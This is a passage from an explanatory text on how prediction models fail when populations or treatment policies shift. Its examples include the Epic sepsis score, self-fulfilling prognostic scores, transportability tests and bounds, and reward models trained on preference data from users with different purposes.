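Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues then checked how much the score depended on what doctors already suspected (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024). They used 77,582 hospital stays at the same centre, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and varied how late in the stay a prediction could be made and still count. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

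| Predictions counted | AUC, Epic score | AUC, simple comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before any of those orders as well | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The comparison model used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. It also did little better than chance in the last row, so part of the drop comes from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, when patients' files contain much less information. But the Epic score started slightly ahead of the comparison model and ended behind it, which suggests that it relied more on signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data probably encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

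This dependence makes the score hard to use at other hospitals, because hospitals differ in how readily they order cultures. It also makes the score less useful at the hospital where it was built, because an alert based on a doctor's order tells that doctor about a patient they are already worried about.

Epic replied that other organisations had used the model with different workflows and published better results. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that the model had cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% and got antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner, without increasing antibiotic use. Patient outcomes are better evidence of benefit than an AUC, and even a weak score could help if its alerts prompt staff to check on patients. But the evidence is mixed, because Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which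 the score did not lead to earlier antibiotics.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which uses decision trees that each hospital can tune on its own records. Its label is Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and organ failure, instead of billing codes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

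That is a large improvement, though both the features and the label still depend on what clinicians do. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the new version still uses the medicines patients have received. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed therefore counted as not having it, and a model that predicts doctors' suspicions would do well on this test.

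The Sepsis-3 definition may also place the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition.

Hospitals can't copy one another's alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to send alerts at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. At those thresholds, 13% of flagged patients at Michigan and 25% at Emory had sepsis. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version of the score and more than 100 were still using the old one.

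### When a score changes the care it learned from

When a hospital starts treating patients according to a score, its later records reflect a different treatment policy. The selection node again points at treatment, but the source and target populations are now the same hospital before and after deployment. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers retrain a model on the new data and deploy it, which changes the data again.

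Accuracy after deployment is then a poor guide to whether the score helps. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy less often because of its side effects. The centre builds a score for six-month survival and reserves the treatment for patients likely to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones.

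Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survive six months. Without it, survival stays at 60% for slow tumours but falls to 20% for fast ones. When the centre adopts the score and stops treating patients with fast tumours, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the survival rates of the two groups are now further apart.

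Checking calibration would reveal the change here, since the score still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score that changes treatment can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if the change made no difference to outcomes, so a useful score should lose calibration. Their proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations of that case, some scores harmed patients while their AUC stayed stable or rose, even without extreme treatment effects.

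The pneumonia score would probably have failed more visibly. It ranked patients with asthma as safe, so if doctors had sent them home, more of them would have died and the AUC would have fallen. But the AUC can also fall when a score helps patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors prevent the low blood pressure with fluids and drugs, the warnings look like false alarms, and the hospital may abandon a score that works.

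Retraining can make a harmful score worse. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance. Such patients then die without ECMO, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

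The radiotherapy and ECMO cases are both hypothetical, so they show how accurate scores can harm patients but not how often this happens. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports a related result from experiments with models whose predictions alter outcomes. A decision rule designed to maximise accuracy greatly improved it, but the paper warns that a deployed model built this way may prescribe too much or too little care.

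Epic's score could also affect the sepsis label used to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which help a patient meet the definition of sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but they think the effect was small because sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels and all four health systems already had alerts from the old version. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

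A prediction of the risk under a specified treatment is more reliable after deployment, because it doesn't depend on how often doctors choose that treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials to find out whether using a score helps patients. These trials give the score to some caregivers and not others, then compare how their patients fare. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials, but warn that they are expensive and can take years, by which time changes in patients or practice may have made the score outdated.

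## How to test for a change of meaning and bound the error

A lender entering a new market has its applicants' files on the first day but may wait two years to find out who defaults. In the meantime it can compare the files with those from the source population and test which mechanisms have changed. When outcomes arrive, it can check the score against them or refit the score. It never sees outcomes for the applicants it rejects, so for them it may only be able to bound the score's error.

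### Finding the mechanism that changed

Analysts can test parts of a selection diagram. If no selection node points at a variable v, then v should depend on its direct causes in the same way in both populations:

P(v|pa(v)) = P*(v|pa(v)),

where pa(v) stands for the direct causes. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, built a test of this equation for each variable in a diagram. They weight people so that the direct causes have the same distribution in both populations, then compare the average value of v. If a difference remains, S points at v.

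A lender who had recorded financial strain could apply this test to the debt mark by checking whether people under strain have a mark equally often in both populations, and whether the same is true of people not under strain. Without a record of strain, the lender learns only that marks have become more common.

Schrouff and colleagues tried the tests on a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service and counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US data and 12.86 points in 1,843 cases from Colombia.

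The tests found changes in every part of the diagram. The Colombian patients were older. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 condition categories differed in frequency. The images also differed among patients with the same age, sex and condition, perhaps partly because Colombian cases could include more photographs. Correcting for the frequency of each condition works when only prevalence has changed, so it would not be enough here.

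In a second application, the model predicted which patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. The source population was 17,641 patients in general intensive-care units, and the target was 10,442 patients in cardiac units at the same medical centre. In the general units, the largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points. Adjusting the predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units reduced that gap to 0.8 points, but the same adjustment widened the gap in the cardiac units to 11.4 points.

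Here the tests flagged age, sex, five other illnesses and the treatments patients received. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that one unrecorded variable, the reason for admission, explains all of these. A test can therefore flag several recorded variables when the change is actually in an unrecorded one. It can also miss a change, because small samples give it little statistical power and it compares only averages. The researchers advise using the tests to find potential problems, not to certify that a feature is stable.

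### Why equal performance can hide wrong risks

In the intensive-care data, the tests found no significant change in how length of stay depends on the recorded variables, but the accuracy gaps still changed. That can happen because average accuracy depends on the mix of patients. Outcomes are harder to predict in a unit with many borderline cases, even if every score keeps its meaning.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, by Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, shows that even with representative data and correct labels, the best possible model will generally perform differently in different groups.

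One of their simulations has the structure group → disease → test result, known as label shift. The disease affects 50% of one group and 10% of the other. In both groups, test results average 1 for people with the disease and −1 for people without it, with a standard deviation of 1. By Bayes' rule, someone with result x has the disease with log-odds

log(π/(1 − π)) + 2x,

where π is the share of their group with the disease. A result of 0 is equally likely with or without the disease, so it leaves a person's risk at the group's average. The table compares a model that ignores the group with one that uses it, when the groups are the same size and each model flags people with a risk above 50%.

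| | Group with 50% prevalence | Group with 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True risk at a test result of 0 | 50% | 10% |
| **Model that ignores the group** | | |
| Risk it assigns at a result of 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Sick people it flags | 72% | 72% |
| Healthy people it flags | 8% | 8% |
| **Model that uses the group** | | |
| Risk it assigns at a result of 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Sick people it flags | 84% | 46% |
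| Healthy people it flags | 16% | 2% |

An auditor who compares error rates would pass the first model, which gives nearly everyone the wrong risk, and reject the second, which gives everyone the right one. The second model misses more than half of the sick people in the low-prevalence group because a moderately high result there is still more likely to come from a healthy person. If missing a sick person is worse than a false alarm, the remedy is to lower the threshold, which leaves the risks unchanged.

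Other causal structures lead to different patterns, so an analyst needs a view about the structure before reading anything into a gap.

| How the groups differ | Does a score that ignores the group give the right risks? | Does it have equal error rates? | What accounts for the performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their features, which cause the outcome (covariate shift) | Yes | Not in general | The features |
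| In how features lead to the outcome (outcome shift) | Not in general | Not in general | Neither features nor outcome alone |
| In how common the outcome is (label shift) | Not in general | Yes | The outcome |
| In how the outcome shows up in the features (presentation shift) | Not in general | Not in general | Neither features nor outcome alone |

To test an explanation from the last column, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match one group's features, then compare the model's performance in the reweighted population with its performance in the group. If the two agree, the difference in features can account for the performance gap. A badly fitted model can also pass this test, so the test doesn't replace checking the risks themselves.

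The check has been applied to Californian census data, where nobody knows the true causal diagram. Adding race and ethnicity to a model of whether someone earns over $50,000 improved its predictions little, and the other features explained more of the gaps between groups. For public health insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and the other features generally didn't explain the gaps. People with the same recorded features therefore seem to have different chances of being publicly insured, depending on their group.

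All of these checks can fail if inclusion in the data depends on the outcome. In another of the simulations, the data include 80% of people without the outcome in each group, but only 50% of people with the outcome in the first group and 25% in the second. Suppose two people, one from each group, have the same features. If both have a true risk of 50%, their risks in the data will be 38% and 24%, and a group comparison or an independence test would find a difference that doesn't exist. If their true risks are 50% and 67%, both risks in the data will be 38%, and the same tests would miss a real difference. Collecting more data in the same way wouldn't correct either error.

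A model learned from the people in the data holds for everyone if its features block every path between inclusion in the data and the outcome. A landlord who accepts tenants by score alone can meet this condition, as long as some applicants with each kind of record are accepted. A landlord who also interviews applicants probably can't, because the interview affects who is accepted and may reveal things that predict missed rent but aren't recorded in the file.

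### Measuring the same thing and predicting equally well

Psychologists found a version of this problem in ability tests long before it came up in machine learning. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores in every group. It has predictive invariance if people with the same score go on to do equally well in every group. *Invariance in Measurement and Prediction* (1997), by the psychometrician Roger Millsap, shows that when groups differ in ability, a test with measurement invariance will generally lack predictive invariance, even though both sound like requirements for a fair test.

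Suppose ability averages 50 in one group and 40 in another, with the same spread in both, and 80% of the variation in scores within each group comes from ability and the rest from luck. With normally distributed ability and luck, the expected ability of someone who scores x in a group with average μ is

0.8x + 0.2μ.

Among people who score 45, expected ability is 46 in the first group and 44 in the second. The test measures ability the same way in both groups, but a score of 45 more often understates ability in the first group and overstates it in the second. If job performance depends on ability in the same way in both groups, a single formula that predicts performance from the score will predict too low for the first group and too high for the second. The difference disappears if the test has no error or the groups have the same average ability.

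The debt mark behaves in the same way when the share of people under strain rises from 30% to 70%. It still appears on the files of 80% of strained people and 10% of others, so it measures strain exactly as before. But marked people now default 48% of the time instead of 41%. For the old score to stay correct for both marked and unmarked people, the mark would have to measure strain much less well, appearing on the files of 99% of strained people and 67% of others.

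If a score is calibrated in two populations, a lender still can't conclude that people in both acquire the same record for the same reasons. Calibration is enough for pricing a loan today, but it gives less assurance about next year, because differences between the populations that cancel out now may not keep doing so.

### Bounds when no formula exists

Before settling for a range, analysts should check whether data from several source populations together determine the answer. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example with two sources, one with observational data and the other with an experiment. Neither is enough alone, but multiplying a factor from each gives the effect in the target population.

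If no combination works, the data may still narrow the risk to a useful range. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls a causal effect partially transportable when the data and diagram confine a probability to a range narrower than 0 to 100%. In the debt mark example, suppose the lender knows that marks have spread to 59% of files, that nothing else has changed, and that the mark itself doesn't cause default. The overall default rate is then still 22%, or 220 people in every 1,000. If all 220 have marks, the default rate among the 590 marked people is about 37%. That is the highest it can be, so the old score of 41% must be too high.

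Further knowledge narrows the range:

| What the lender knows, besides the above | Possible default rate among marked people |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0% to 37% |
| 30% of people are strained, and they default at 50% and others at 10%, with or without a mark | 10% to 30% |
| Also, strained people are at least as likely to have a mark as before | 26% to 30% |

The second row could come from a single survey of strain in the source population. If strain had risen instead, the lender could use the same survey's finding that 80% of strained people and 10% of others have marks. From the 59% of people who now have marks, the lender could work out that 70% are strained and that marked people default 48% of the time. A lender who can't tell which change has occurred knows only that the default rate among marked people is either 10 to 30% or 48%. That is too wide a range for setting an interest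 rate, but it rules out 41%.

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give a general method for finding the highest error a model could have in the target. It works as follows for one yes-or-no feature x and outcome y:

1. Replace the unknown hidden factors with a few types of person. For x there are two types, those who have the feature and those who don't. For y there are four: y is always 0, always 1, the same as x, or the opposite of x. That makes eight combinations, and a causal model is a set of eight probabilities that sum to 1.
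2. Require the model for each source population to reproduce that population's data.
3. Wherever no selection node points at a variable, require its types to be equally common in the source and the target.
4. Among all the target models that remain, find the one in which the predictor makes the most errors.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the result is the tightest possible limit given the data and the diagram. The number of types grows quickly with the number of variables, so for larger problems they replace the list with neural networks and search for the worst case using gradient methods.

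One simulation of this method uses an outcome with ten causes. The features also include W, which shares a hidden cause with the outcome, and Z, which is mainly an effect of the outcome. How often the causes occur and how W is produced may differ in the target population.

| Features used | Error in the two sources | Error in one possible target | Error in the worst possible target |
|---|---|---|---|
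| The causes and W | 1% and 4% | 49% | 90% |
| The causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% and 5% | 4% | about 5% |

Someone choosing by accuracy in the sources would pick the worst of the three. Restricting the model to causes makes it stable but sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily, because Z's mechanism doesn't change.

Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested models on deciding whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. The digit's colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two sources, but could have any relationship to the label in the target. A model trained normally had a worst-case error of about 95% because it had learned to rely on colour. Two standard methods for making models robust had worst-case errors of 90% and 65%, still worse than guessing. The researchers then alternated between finding the worst target for the current model and retraining the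 model on data from all the worst targets so far. This reduced the worst-case error to about 25%, the same as for a model given only grey images. Only their method had the diagram, which gave it an advantage in the comparison.

In this approach, a mechanism with a selection node may change by any amount, so the range can be too wide to use. Felekis and colleagues let the analyst limit the size of the change as well. They draw on causal abstraction theory, which relates models that describe a system in different variables or at different levels of detail, but they use only the special case in which both populations have the same variables and the same arrows. A lender whose two markets record different fields would still have to match the fields first.

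One method learns a map that adjusts results from the source population to fit the target population. It then adds a margin for error in the map, the largest allowed change in the mechanisms, and changes in background factors. This gives a range even without data from the target, though the worked-out algorithm assumes linear effects.

The range can miss the true value if the stated limit is too small. In one simulation, a hidden factor affected both treatment and outcome, and the treatment's effect was 0.5 larger in the target than in the source. The true average outcome under treatment was 1.80. When the researchers allowed for a change of up to 0.2 in either direction, the narrower of their two kinds of range reached only 1.72. When they allowed for 0.5 or more, it contained the true value.

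### Refitting the score without a diagram

Nearly all of these methods need a causal diagram, and nobody knows the true one. Schrouff and colleagues call the value of their diagrams "purely illustrative". A lender could instead skip the diagram, wait for some outcomes in the new market and refit the score.

Where outcomes become available for everyone, using outcomes from the target population is usually the better plan, because they estimate P*(y|z) directly, whatever caused the features. A small sample may be enough. With outcomes for 100 marked borrowers, the observed default rate would usually fall within about 9 points of the true rate, which is enough to tell 26% from 41%.

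The lender can test whether the source data are still useful by splitting the target sample in half, as *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) suggests. The lender fits one model to the first half plus all the source data, fits another to the first half alone, and keeps whichever predicts the second half better. With n target outcomes, the extra error from not knowing in advance which model to use is at most proportional to √(1/n), so four times as many outcomes halve the bound. In simulations where the source contained all the relevant mechanisms, a more elaborate version of this procedure matched a method given the causal diagram after about 5 to 15 target examples. Where the source lacked a needed mechanism, the procedure did about as well as using target data alone, and models that pooled all the data did much worse.

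These results assume that there are no hidden common causes and that every combination of features occurs in both populations. Fitting a model only to target data doesn't require the first assumption, so there is still a case for refitting when hidden common causes exist.

But refitting can use only the fields someone has chosen to record. Refitting the debt-mark score gives marked people a risk of 26%, which is right on average, although some of them have a 50% risk and others 10%. To separate them, the lender has to think of asking about income or the kind of debt. A landlord who has rent records but no field for vouchers has the same problem. Both need a list of plausible reasons why people with the same record might have different risks, but they don't need a complete diagram. Refitting also repeats the old error on new data if the label misses what people care about, such as when it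 measures cost instead of need.

Testing is harder when outcomes are missing. The SafeRent settlement allows scores for voucher holders once an outside body has validated the scores, but landlords have no rent records for the applicants they turned away. A lender or landlord can fill this gap by accepting a random 5% of applicants below the cutoff and counting each of them twenty times when refitting the score. This leads to some extra defaults.

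A hospital can't withhold intensive care at random from patients with asthma and pneumonia to see how many would die. In the invented example, 900 of the source hospital's 1,000 such patients received intensive care and 48 of them died, as did 6 of the other 100. From those records alone, the death rate if none of the 1,000 had received intensive care could be between 0.6% and 90.6%. If we assume that intensive care never kills anyone, the lower limit rises to 5.4%, because the 48 patients who died with it would also have died without it. The true rate in the example is 15%. To estimate it more closely, the hospital would need to know how ill each patient was and how often such patients die on an ordinary ward.

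## Reward models trained on users with different purposes

A reward model ranks answers from an AI system, much as a risk score ranks people. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, then use it to train the system to give answers that score highly. The system's learned objective, meaning what it actually pursues, therefore depends on who made the choices and why. Two people can prefer the same answer for different reasons, just as two applicants can have the same debt mark for different reasons. If the system's later users have different purposes from the people who made the choices, the reward model can mislead in the same way as a risk score.

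### From choices to rewards

A developer shows someone a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and records which answer the person prefers. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

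Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer wins 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if its reward is higher by 3. To fit the model, developers usually replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

They then train the AI system to maximise the average reward of its answers, minus a penalty for moving too far from the way it answered before. Without the penalty, training would push the system towards answers that the reward model overrates.

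We can infer only differences in reward from people's choices. If we add 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt, the model predicts the same choices as before. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a reward model scored identical answers about 0.24 higher when the demographic attribute in the prompt was white or male. That constant had no effect on a training method that compares answers only within a prompt. But the reward model also gave a bonus to answers tailored to the prompt they were scored with, and this did affect training because it changed the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

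### When choices show what people would prefer

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each comparison as a small experiment. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the choice is the outcome. They suppose that each person would make some choice for every possible prompt and pair of answers, although the data show only the few that the person saw. Three assumptions together make the rest identifiable:

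- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that prompt and those answers.
- No confounding: the prompt and answers people see are unrelated to the choices they would make.
- Overlap: every prompt and pair of answers has some chance of being shown.

Under these assumptions, the share of people shown the pair who preferred y equals the share who would prefer it if everybody saw the pair. Inverting σ then gives the difference in reward. If 75% prefer y, its reward is higher by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1.

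The second assumption fails easily, because many datasets record the choices of people who wrote the prompts themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. Purpose or background is then a common cause of the prompt and the choice (prompt ← purpose → choice). A model fitted to these data learns what people who ask specialised questions prefer, which can differ from what everyone else would prefer given the same answers. Holding purpose fixed solves this only if the dataset records it and includes every purpose with every kind of prompt and answer.

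Assigning prompts at random removes the confounding, but people with different purposes may still disagree, and their choices then don't reveal how strongly each group feels. Suppose the first answer's reward is higher by 1 for 70% of users, and the second's is higher by 5 for the other 30%. The first answer wins 51% of comparisons, although the second's average reward is 0.8 higher. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can learn the ranking by average reward without some information about the people who made the choices.

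Overlap can't hold for literal text, since most pairs of answers are seen by at most one person. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a few latent features capture everything about a text that affects its reward. Some describe the prompt, such as its topic or type of task. Others describe the answer in the context of the prompt, such as whether it is correct, how long it is and whether it follows instructions. A developer can then predict choices between new answers from choices between old answers with the same features, so only combinations of features need to overlap.

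Features of the prompt can affect which of two answers gets the higher reward, even though both answers share them. A summary should be more concise than a story, so the same added length can lower the reward for a summary and raise it for a story. Some combinations of features are also rare in ordinary data. For example, few answers are both complete and brief.

### Two experiments on overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's first experiment tested what happens when two features nearly always go together. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI answers scored from 0 to 5 for qualities including truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label pairs of answers. They trained the reward models on the text and labels, but not the scores.

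Each of the four training sets had 15,000 pairs of answers. The sets differed in how strongly the difference in truthfulness between the two answers correlated with their difference in instruction-following. The researchers tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on "reversed" pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

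| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the features conflict (approximate) | 50% | 40% | 30% | 14% |
| Accuracy on familiar pairs | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on reversed pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

The first row comes from their formula for normally distributed scores, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. This row explains the result, because only pairs in which the features conflict show how much weight each feature deserves. If one answer is better on both features, any positive weights predict the same choice. An ordinary test on familiar pairs would miss most of the damage, since accuracy on those pairs fell by less than 2 points. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third column is the closest to ordinary data.

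Even at 0.9 some conflicting pairs remain, so a large enough dataset would fix the problem. The second experiment included a case with no overlap. It used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with different kinds of prompt for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels showing which answer someone with the other purpose would have chosen, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often a user's purpose matched the type of prompt, from half the time to always.

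Three reward models were trained on 30,000 comparisons, with the user's purpose recorded. The base model took purpose as an additional input. The two-headed model learned a single representation of the text and passed it to a separate output for each purpose. The adversarial model added a network that predicted the purpose from the representation, and the representation was trained to make that prediction fail. This was meant to remove information about the type of prompt that was irrelevant to the reward. The table gives accuracy on new pairs where the prompt did not match the purpose.

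| Share of training prompts that matched the user's purpose | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

When purpose and prompt type were perfectly correlated, all three models did little better than guessing on mismatched pairs, and the more elaborate models did slightly worse than the base model. All three scored between 64% and 68% on matched pairs, so an ordinary test would again not have revealed the problem. Architecture helped only once the data contained some mismatched pairs. When 10% of the pairs were mismatched, the adversarial model gained more than 5 points and the base model only 1.

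The adversarial model's accuracy on matched pairs fell slightly, from 68.4% to 66.3%, as the share of matched prompts in training fell from 100% to 50%. The mismatched labels were synthetic, so real people might have chosen differently.

### A selection diagram for new users

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask what users would choose if they saw other texts, but a developer may also want to know what other users would choose. The selection diagram for that question here is this reference's own. Purpose affects the prompt, the prompt affects the answers, and all of them affect the choice:

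purpose → prompt → answers → choice, with further arrows from purpose and prompt to choice.

Suppose first that the two populations differ only in their mix of purposes, so the selection node S points at purpose. Holding purpose c and the texts fixed then makes the choice l independent of S, which is the S-admissibility condition. The transport formula is

P*(l|x, y, y′) = Σ_c P(l|x, y, y′, c) P*(c|x).

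In an invented example, half of a medical assistant's source users are experts and half are lay people. Experts ask technical questions 30% of the time and lay people 10%. The developer wants to offer the assistant to a population that is only 10% experts.

| | Source | Target, if only the mix differs | Target, if experts also judge differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts among all users | 50% | 10% | 10% |
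| Experts among people asking technical questions | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Experts who prefer the detailed answer | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Lay people who prefer the detailed answer | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone asking technical questions who prefers it | 75% | 45% | 35% |

A reward model fitted to the source gives the detailed answer a reward 1.1 higher than the plain answer. Most people who ask the question in the target prefer the plain answer, so training on this reward model would push the system towards the less popular answer. If purposes are recorded, the developer can correct this by weighting each expert's comparison by 0.2 and each lay person's by 1.8, which are the ratios of each group's share in the target to its share in the source. This gives the correct figure of 45%.

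In the last column, S also has an arrow into the choice. Perhaps the target's experts are nurses who need a quick answer on a ward, while the source's experts were researchers. Reweighting still gives 45%, but the true figure is 35%. The prompts and the recorded mix of purposes are the same in both target columns, so distinguishing them requires choices made by the target's own users.

Reweighting also needs overlap. If no lay person in the source had asked a technical question, the 30% would be unknown. If only a few had, each of their choices would get a large weight and the estimate would be unstable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common compromise: raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate steadier but leaves some of the original bias.

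Many preference datasets don't record who made each choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that training on such anonymous choices can lead to at most one set of preferences, however the developer selects the questions. If the developer weights each person's choices separately, training can reach any weighted average of the individuals' preferences.

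A reward model can learn judgements that all users share without reweighting. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that if all users consistently prefer safe behaviour to unsafe behaviour, a single reward model fitted to enough of their choices ranks safe behaviour higher. They also prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the model reproduces that group's entire ranking. In a simulated running task, most users wanted the agent to stand still, and they supplied ten times as much data as the minority who wanted it to move fast. The learned reward ranked safe movement above unsafe movement, as both groups wanted, but it also scored standing still too highly. A developer who reused it for a task that needed speed would have carried over the majority's goal of standing still along with the safety rule.

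All of this assumes that the reward model should predict what the target users prefer. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that annotators can have other roles. They may apply the designers' judgements to new cases, in which case a new mix of users is no reason to change the reward. They may supply evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, in which case expertise matters more than representativeness. Or they may have authority to decide as representatives of the public, which requires a random or representative sample. Developers have to decide which role annotators have before choosing a target population, and the role may differ between truthfulness and tone within a single product.

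### Reward models tested on other people's choices

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others that cover the same broad quality. The table gives the helpfulness results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the datasets' original labels.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
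|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Each reward model was most accurate on the dataset it was trained on. Across helpfulness and harmlessness and two families of models, reward models trained on another dataset were on average 5.2 points less accurate than those trained on the target dataset's own labels. But a Llama model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data scored 92.6% on another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 89.3% for the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Transfer in the opposite direction reduced accuracy by nearly 8 points.

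These figures can't show which mechanism changed. HelpSteer3 prompts are more than three times as long as Anthropic's, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 instead of people. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, answers, annotators and labelling rules all vary together, so the selection diagram would need a selection node at nearly every variable.

Comparing users across countries comes closer to changing only the users. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM, a dataset in which people in many countries rated their conversations with AI systems. A general-purpose reward model predicted the choices of users in seven countries with an average accuracy of 58.6%. Its accuracy was 64.1% for South Africa but only 51.6% for Mexico, close to guessing. Further training on the choices of each country's users raised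 the average to 62.1% and Mexico's accuracy to 60.9%, but lowered South Africa's to 61.8%.

Part of the average gain may come from learning the style of PRISM conversations instead of anything about a country. Training on PRISM users from other countries would separate the two effects. Most preferences seem to be shared. When Oh and colleagues trained only on the choices that went against the general model, average accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing.

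Developers who have some choices from the target can learn useful weights without a diagram or any record of purpose. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) did this in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They had 155,577 choices by users of Arena, a site where people compare AI answers, and a target set of 6,796 expert or verified preferences about science, mathematics and coding. They calculated how a small change in the weight of each Arena choice would alter the trained model's error on the target set, and adjusted the weights to reduce that error. The resulting model's loss, a measure of error, was 15% lower on new target pairs than with equal weights. But weights can only change the mix of judgements already in the data, so they cannot recover something the nurses in the invented example want if no source user wanted it.

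### Choices without a stable preference

So far we have assumed that each choice expresses a preference the person would express again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many choices don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and that their answers to the same question months apart can be nearly unrelated.

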